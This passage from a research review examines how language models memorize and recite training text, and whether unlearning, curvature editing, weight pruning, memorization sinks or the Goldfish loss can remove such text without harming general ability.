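$$R=\frac{p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{none}}}$$

The version for attention exchanges the roles of the two components. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
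|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 48% |
| In | 34% | 22% | 49% |
| Out | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| *R* | 24/40 = 60% | 12/40 = 30% | 1/2 = 50% |

In layer A, the treatment model's MLP output raises the success rate by 40 points, and the control's MLP raises it by 24 when given the right input. In layer B, the control's MLP raises it by only 12, so training on the injected text has probably changed that layer's MLP more. The value for layer C is almost meaningless because the MLP there barely affects the outcome. Huang and colleagues also note that *R* is meaningful only when the denominator is large enough.

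Huang, Yang and Potts applied this to 2,000 tokens from 120 recited sequences, some of them shuffled. The 160m models were trained from step 80,000, with each text appearing once per 10,000 examples. The control model already predicted about 25% of the tokens correctly without any swap. The researchers excluded these tokens from the rest of the analysis, but they are the experiment's most direct evidence that ordinary prediction contributes to recitation. The share is presumably higher for natural text, since a model is unlikely to predict the order of a shuffled text it wasn't trained on.

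For the remaining tokens, transferring the last layer's states made the control produce the memorized token 85% of the time. This is mainly a check that the two models' states are compatible, because only the conversion to probabilities remains after that layer. *R* was above 50% for most attention and MLP layers, but around 30% for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and the attention components in layers 1 and 4. Huang and colleagues think these components are likely to store memorized information.

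Some swaps made the control model produce one or two memorized tokens, but almost none made it produce four in a row. Huang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the information is distributed across tokens. The result could also arise because the swaps affect only positions in the trigger prefix, so the control model must process every later token with weights that weren't trained on the passage. Even if the treatment model stored the passage in one small component, the control model would lack that component at each new position and fail in the same way.

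### What a high ratio can show

In these interventions, the control's component receives its input from a model that has memorized the text. A high *R* therefore shows that the control can carry out one step of the computation once the earlier steps have supplied the memorized information, but not where that information came from. Biderman and colleagues read more into the result in their 2026 position paper, taking it to mean that more than half of the successful interventions needed nothing beyond ordinary language modeling components.

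If a treatment model differed from its control only in one layer 1 MLP, which contained everything it had learned about the text, *R* would be close to zero for that MLP. It would be close to 100% for every later component that mattered, since their weights are the same in both models. A local store would therefore produce high values in most layers. The evidence against a purely local store is that several components have low values, and that even these are around 30% rather than zero.

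The experiment's design also makes high ratios more likely. Both models start from the same checkpoint and train on nearly the same data, so most of their weights will be similar regardless of how recitation works. It would help to know the ratio for something else that only the treatment model had learned, such as a new fact. If that ratio were also above 50% in most layers, the result would be weak evidence about recitation in particular.

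Dentan and colleagues found some evidence that the sharing is only partial. In their analysis, the upper layers' attention mattered most for identifying recalled text, while intermediate layers mattered more for text that the model had not memorized. They conclude that the language modeling abilities used in recall differ from the general-purpose ones. However, they trained classifiers on attention weights and did not alter the weights to see whether recall would stop. Studies that did disable attention heads disagree about how concentrated memorization is. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) reduced recitation by removing quite different sets of heads. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) could stop it by intervening on a single head in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

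Model size also limits the evidence. The dependency analysis includes a check on the 6.9b model, but the cross-model test covers only 160m models, which have 12 layers and comparatively little capacity to separate functions.

### Training with frozen attention

Huang and colleagues also asked which components must change for a model to memorize a text. Starting from the 160m checkpoint at step 80,000, they trained one set of models that updated only the MLP weights, one that updated only the attention weights, and one with no restrictions.

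Neither restricted model could memorize a text that appeared once per 50,000 examples. When the text appeared once per 10,000, the models with frozen attention recited about 40 tokens on average, roughly 80% as many as the unrestricted ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that memorization requires changes to the MLPs, but that a model can largely reuse its existing attention mechanisms if the text occurs often enough.

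The second half of that conclusion is well supported at the higher rate, but the first half is less certain because the attention-only models had about half as many weights available. The MLPs contain 35% of this model's weights and the attention heads only 17%. The experiment also shows where a model *can* store a text when it has no alternative. An unrestricted model may still store part of the text in the attention weights, as the low *R* for attention in layers 1 and 4 suggests.

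### Small circuits that start a recitation

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) searched GPT-Neo 125M for a circuit, a small set of connections between a model's components that reproduces a behavior of the whole model. GPT-Neo 125M has about 32,500 such connections. The search used 4,047 passages from the Pile's Wikipedia articles. Given 50 tokens of any of these passages, the model recites the next 50 exactly.

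Huang, Yang and Potts shortened each prompt until the model no longer continued it with the memorized text, then built two tasks around the point where the model diverged. The first task concerns whether the model starts reciting. One prompt describes a South Korean fencer. The memorized text continues with a period, but the model predicts "who". This prompt is paired with a similar one about a sprinter, which the model has not memorized but does continue with a period. The second task concerns whether the model keeps reciting. Both prompts begin with the same text, but one adds the next memorized token and the other adds the token the model predicts instead.

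For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest set of connections where exchanging signals between the paired prompts had at least 85% of the effect of exchanging them everywhere. The set for the decision to start had 141 connections, or 0.43% of the total, and produced 95% of the full effect. The set for staying on the path had 14, or 0.04%, and produced 98%. Exchanging signals in random sets of connections had almost no effect.

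The decision circuit also worked on the other task, where exchanging its signals cut the model's accuracy on the memorized token from 97% to 13%, as much as exchanging all the model's signals did. The 14-connection circuit had only about 40% of the full effect on the decision task. Both circuits could stop recitation in GitHub code, emails and web pages, but were much less able to induce it. On web pages, one raised accuracy on the memorized token from 5% to 24% and the other to 47%, compared with 91% for the full model.

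Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small circuit controls when the model uses memorized content, while the content itself is spread through the model. This is compatible with the Pythia results, which indicate that no single state in the prompt contains the whole passage. A few connections could still trigger the recitation.

The evidence that these circuits are specific to memorization is weak. In the decision task, the signals that make the model write a period come from a prompt it has not memorized, so the circuit may just carry ordinary information about when a sentence should end. In one pair from the second task, the memorized prompt ends with "Pakistani field" and the model continues with "hockey", which requires little memorization. The size of the decision circuit ranged from 141 to 3,769 connections depending on the measure. Both circuits failed when the researchers replaced signals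 with zeros or averages instead of signals from the paired prompt, although such crude replacements can disrupt a model in any case.

Lasy and colleagues had no comparison model trained without the passages. Repeating their search on a treatment model and then testing the same connections in its control would show whether the circuit contains anything the model learned from the memorized text.

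## Whether memorized text can be removed without harming the model

Huang and colleagues drew two predictions about unlearning from their account of triggers. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces chosen training content, and the usual methods work on one prompt per text. If many prompts can lead to the internal states that start a recitation, blocking one prompt should leave the others working. And if recitation uses the same components as ordinary prediction, a method strong enough to block every prompt should make the model worse in general. Their experiments test the first prediction much more thoroughly than the second.

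### Unlearning under altered prompts

Huang, Yang and Potts tested three methods from two 2024 attempts to locate memorized text. Stoehr and colleagues had traced it mainly to an attention head, while Chang and colleagues had traced it to neurons in the MLPs. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, taking ten steps that make the memorized continuation less probable. Sparse fine-tuning changes only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. Neuron pruning finds the 0.1% of neurons that matter most to the text and switches them off.

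The researchers tested GPT-Neo 125M on 90 sequences it had memorized. Given a 50-token prompt from any of them, the model could recite the next 50 tokens. After making the model unlearn a sequence, the researchers tried about 1,000 altered prompts. Some started later in the text or extended up to 20 tokens into the memorized continuation. In the others, the researchers replaced one word with a similar word suggested by ChatGPT. The table gives the number of tokens that matched the memorized text, using the longest match for each kind of altered prompt.

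| Method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Substituted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 ± 18 | 35 ± 15 | 31 ± 21 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 ± 20 | 36 ± 16 | 34 ± 21 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 ± 4 | 14 ± 8 | 11 ± 10 |

For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of sequences the model recited in full rose from 22% with the original prompts to 56% with the altered ones. Pruning was more robust to the altered prompts, but the pruned model often repeated itself.

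One of the sequences is Shakespeare's first sonnet. The original prompt ends at "But as the riper should by time decease", and the next line should be "His tender heir might bear his memory". After pruning, the model instead wrote a line of imitation verse and then repeated a saying about travel and books. When the prompt was extended to "Feed'st thy light's", the pruned model finished the passage correctly, from "flame with self-substantial fuel" to "Thyself thy foe". Changing "thereby" to "thereThrough" in the original prompt also made the model produce the line about the tender heir, after which it continued with verse of its own.

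### How far the altered prompts support the argument

As with the memorization length, taking the best of many prompts raises the score by itself. If each of 1,000 prompts had an independent 0.1% chance of producing a full recitation, at least one would succeed 63% of the time:

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

Real prompts for the same text are not independent, so the effect is smaller than this, but the comparison with a single original prompt is still uneven. Much of pruning's rise from 4 tokens to 11 or 14 might come from the extra attempts. Running the same search on text that the model had never memorized would show how much. A match of 50 tokens is very unlikely to be luck, so the rise in full recitation is better evidence that the text was still recoverable.

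Some shifted prompts also contain part of the answer. In the sonnet example, the longer prompt supplies 18 of the 31 words that the model was supposed to have forgotten. Continuing a passage may well be easier than starting it, a distinction that Lasy and colleagues drew with their two circuits. This can't explain all of the results, because the prompts with substituted words contain none of the answer and still recovered 31 and 34 tokens after the two fine-tuning methods.

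Gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning also left the model able to reproduce more than a fifth of the sequences in full from the prompts they were meant to block. Ten steps of training may have been too few. A stronger version of either method might do better on the altered prompts, or it might damage the model, and the experiment doesn't show which.

The results also don't show that the triggers are abstract. Many of the substitutions hardly preserve meaning. In a notice from a California court, "NOT TO BE PUBLISHED" became "stay PUBLISHED", and in another example the substitution changed digits in a long hexadecimal string. In both cases the model still recited the rest of the text after gradient ascent. A hexadecimal string has no meaning for an abstract state to represent, so these cases are more simply explained if training against one prompt blocked recitation so narrowly that almost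 any change to the prompt restored it.

Huang and colleagues state in their abstract that unlearning methods degrade the model, but they give little evidence of this and report no perplexity or benchmark scores for the models they edited. Their own evidence concerns only pruning, and consists of the repetitive outputs and a fall of 0.094 in accuracy on comparison sequences, against a fall of 0.248 on the targeted ones. They rely on Stoehr and colleagues and Chang and colleagues for evidence that unlearning worsens perplexity. The tests show that three particular methods often leave memorized text recoverable from a small model, but they do not establish whether removing memorized text must harm the model. Later studies have addressed that question more directly.

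### Natural text is harder to remove than random strings

If entanglement is why removing memorized text harms a model, the harm should depend on the kind of text. A random string has little in common with ordinary language, so a model should be able to lose it with little harm. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested this on small models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. One model was trained on 100 ordinary stories and another on 100 stories with random tokens attached, with each story repeated 128 times. Both were also trained on 20,000 stories that appeared once.

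The researchers then used pruning and integrated gradients, a method that scores each neuron's contribution to an output, to find the neurons responsible for the repeated text and switch them off. With both methods, removing natural stories harmed the model's predictions on new stories more than removing random strings did. Integrated gradients removed the random strings very effectively but worked poorly on the natural stories.

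This is better evidence for entanglement than the altered prompts, because it measures the damage from applying the same removal methods to two kinds of text. Ghosal and colleagues also prove, for a simplified two-layer linear network and under certain assumptions, that gradient descent does not reach a solution that separates memorization from general features. The comparison suggests that phone numbers and passwords may be easier to remove than news articles or passages from novels. However, the models were trained on only about 16 million tokens of very uniform text, so the difference could be much larger or smaller in a large model.

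### Editing a 7-billion-parameter model by curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that memorization is at least partly separable. Curvature is how sharply the model's loss (its prediction error) rises when its weights move in a given direction. Earlier research had found high curvature around individual memorized examples. Merullo and colleagues point out that the directions involved in memorization have low curvature when averaged over many texts, because each memorized text is sensitive to a different direction.

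Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten memorized passages has a curvature of 10 in its own private direction and zero in the other nine passages' directions. An eleventh direction is shared, with a curvature of 3 for every passage. Averaged over the ten passages, each private direction has a curvature of only 1, while the shared direction still has 3. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove memorized details and leave shared mechanisms in place.

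To find these directions, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B. For each weight matrix $W$ they recorded the vectors entering it and the gradients at its output. The main directions of variation in these two sets, $v_j$ and $u_i$, let them rewrite the matrix as a sum of simple components:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top},\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}Wv_j$$

The curvature of each component is approximately $\lambda_i\mu_j$, where $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ measure how strongly the gradients and inputs vary along $u_i$ and $v_j$. The researchers kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two of the MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25. The edit requires no list of memorized texts, although they used such texts to choose the layers.

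They compared it with Balanced Subnet, a method that does use a list and learns which MLP weights to switch off. The table shows exact recitation for two sets of text that were not used to train or tune the methods, then perplexity on ordinary text and accuracy on several benchmarks.

| Measure | Unedited | Curvature edit | Balanced Subnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation of training text | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
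| Recitation of historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity | 19.0 | 22.8 | 23.6 |
| Boolean logic | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Science questions with the relevant fact supplied (OpenBookQA) | 88.8% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| Trivia questions from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |

The curvature edit nearly eliminated recitation of the training text without harming logical reasoning or the use of facts given in the prompt. That counts against a strong version of the inseparability claim, in which removing memorized text makes a model worse at everything. But perplexity rose by the equivalent of about a quarter of a bit per token on ordinary text, and the model became much worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20,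 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall of rarely mentioned facts dropped most, with accuracy at naming company chief executives falling by 78% relative to the unedited model.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall, like recitation, depend on specialized directions in the weights. But Balanced Subnet suppressed the training text almost as well as their method while keeping far more of the model's factual knowledge and arithmetic, so stopping recitation doesn't have to cause such large losses. However, it left most of the historical quotations intact, and the edited model often responded to memorized prompts by repeating the word "measure". The model may have learned to detect a certain kind of memorized text and produce nonsense while the text remains in its weights.

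The researchers also repeated the shifted-prompt test. The average match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens after the curvature edit and from 4.6 to 9.8 after Balanced Subnet. They describe both as more robust than the older methods because the match had risen by 16 tokens after gradient ascent. The match roughly doubled in all three cases, but an attacker using shifted prompts recovers fewer tokens after the newer methods, on average about 13 of a 48-token passage after the curvature edit. The researchers didn't rerun the word substitutions. They don't claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some of them back.

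### Switching off a very small set of weights

Eichin and colleagues stopped recitation with a much smaller change. They estimated how much each weight in Pythia 1B had contributed during training to learning 64 memorized sequences. Then they set the most influential weights to zero, leaving the embeddings (the vectors that represent individual tokens) unchanged. Zeroing 0.002% of the weights, or at most about 20,000 of the model's billion, stopped it from reciting any of the 64 sequences. Its loss on sequences it had not memorized rose by less than 0.1, equivalent to a rise in perplexity of at most about 10%. Similar interventions worked in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

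This is only limited evidence against the claim that memorized text is hard to isolate, because they chose the weights using the same 64 sequences on which they measured success, and they prompted the model only with the original 32 tokens of each. They did not try shifted or reworded prompts, other memorized texts, or benchmarks of general abilities. In the GPT-Neo experiment, gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning also looked considerably better before anyone varied the prompts.

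A weight can also be necessary for recitation without storing any of the text. Many of the selected weights were in attention layers, and disabling one attention head in the first layer of Pythia 1B left the model able to recite only 6 of the 64 sequences and raised its loss on other text by 0.25. One head in the first layer is unlikely to contain 58 different passages. It more likely helps the model recognize the prompt. If so, the passages remain in the model, and another prompt might still elicit them. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small circuit controls access to widely spread content, which would explain the result in the same way.

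The same study also provides less direct evidence about entanglement. By step 10,000 of training, Pythia 1B could already predict more than 80% of the tokens in the sequences it would eventually memorize. Its score on BLiMP, a test of basic English grammar, levelled off at about the same point. Ghosal and colleagues similarly found that their small models' predictions improved on repeated and new stories at the same time. Memorization therefore begins before general learning is finished. But two abilities can develop together without using the same weights, so the timing is weak evidence that they are inseparable.

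Eichin and colleagues also found that training on other text tended to undo what the model had learned about memorized sequences with more than five exact copies in the training data, which would explain why the model needed repetition to memorize them. Other text had almost no such effect on memorized sequences with five or fewer copies. If some memories do lie in directions that other text hardly uses, it should be possible to remove them with little harm to the model. However, some of the rare sequences may have uncounted near-copies.

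### Changing how the model trains

All of these methods try to remove memorized text from a model that has already been trained. The Stanford AI Lab post on the Pythia experiments suggests intervening earlier, by removing duplicates from the training data or changing the training objective. Even if ordinary training entangles memorization with general ability, a different procedure might keep them separate.

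Ghosal and colleagues first tried to force memorized text into separate neurons by letting repeated stories update only one group and all other stories only another. The model learned more slowly, and deleting the neurons for repeated stories afterwards still made it worse, because the remaining neurons had adapted to them during training.

Their alternative keeps 70% of the MLP neurons active for every text and reserves the other 30% as "memorization sinks". Each text has an identifier that always activates the same subset of the sinks. Other texts rarely activate exactly that subset, so details of the text can build up there without being overwritten. In the shared neurons, these details keep fading between repetitions. After training, the researchers delete all the sinks.

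In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The models still predicted new stories about as well as models trained in the ordinary way. This shows that entanglement depends partly on the training procedure. The separation was incomplete, though, and the researchers measured loss rather than recitation, so it is unclear how much text someone could still extract. The method also requires knowing which documents are copies of each other. It still worked when the identifiers were wrong 10% of the time, but much less well at 50%.

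A simpler change is the Goldfish loss, introduced in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024). It leaves some tokens out of the training objective:

$$L=-\frac{1}{\sum_i g_i}\sum_i g_i\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $g_i$ is 0 for the omitted tokens and 1 for the rest. A fixed function of the preceding tokens determines which ones to omit, so the same gaps appear every time a passage recurs. The model never learns which tokens belong in those gaps, so when it starts to reproduce the passage, it should diverge from the text at one of them.

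Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, used a variant of this loss to train Apertus, a pair of open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They inserted book passages up to 128 times among 15 trillion tokens of training data, then prompted the models to continue them for 500 tokens. They scored the output with Rouge-L, the share of the original that it reproduces in the same order, with gaps allowed. Both models stayed near 0.18, about the score for unrelated books, at every number of exposures and with prompts of up to 5,000 tokens. Greedy decoding often produced repetitive text, which could have hidden some memorization, but sampling more varied output did not raise the scores.

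For comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model in *Positional Fragility in LLMs* scored 0.965 after 128 exposures with the ordinary loss. But that model trained on only 83 billion tokens. Apertus's copies were spread over 9 trillion tokens for one set of passages and 3 trillion for another, so each copy had between 36 and 108 times as much other text around it. Wei and colleagues found that models memorize less from the same number of copies when the dataset is larger, so this dilution probably explains some of Apertus's apparent resistance. Training two otherwise identical models at that scale, one with each loss, would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of dilution.

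Apertus does recite some texts. Of 10,672 test passages, 22 scored 0.7 or higher, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. Hernández-Cano and colleagues attribute this to near-copies elsewhere in the training data. The function that chooses the gaps uses the preceding 50 tokens, so an extra line break can move the gaps. The model can then learn from one version of a passage the tokens that are left out of another.
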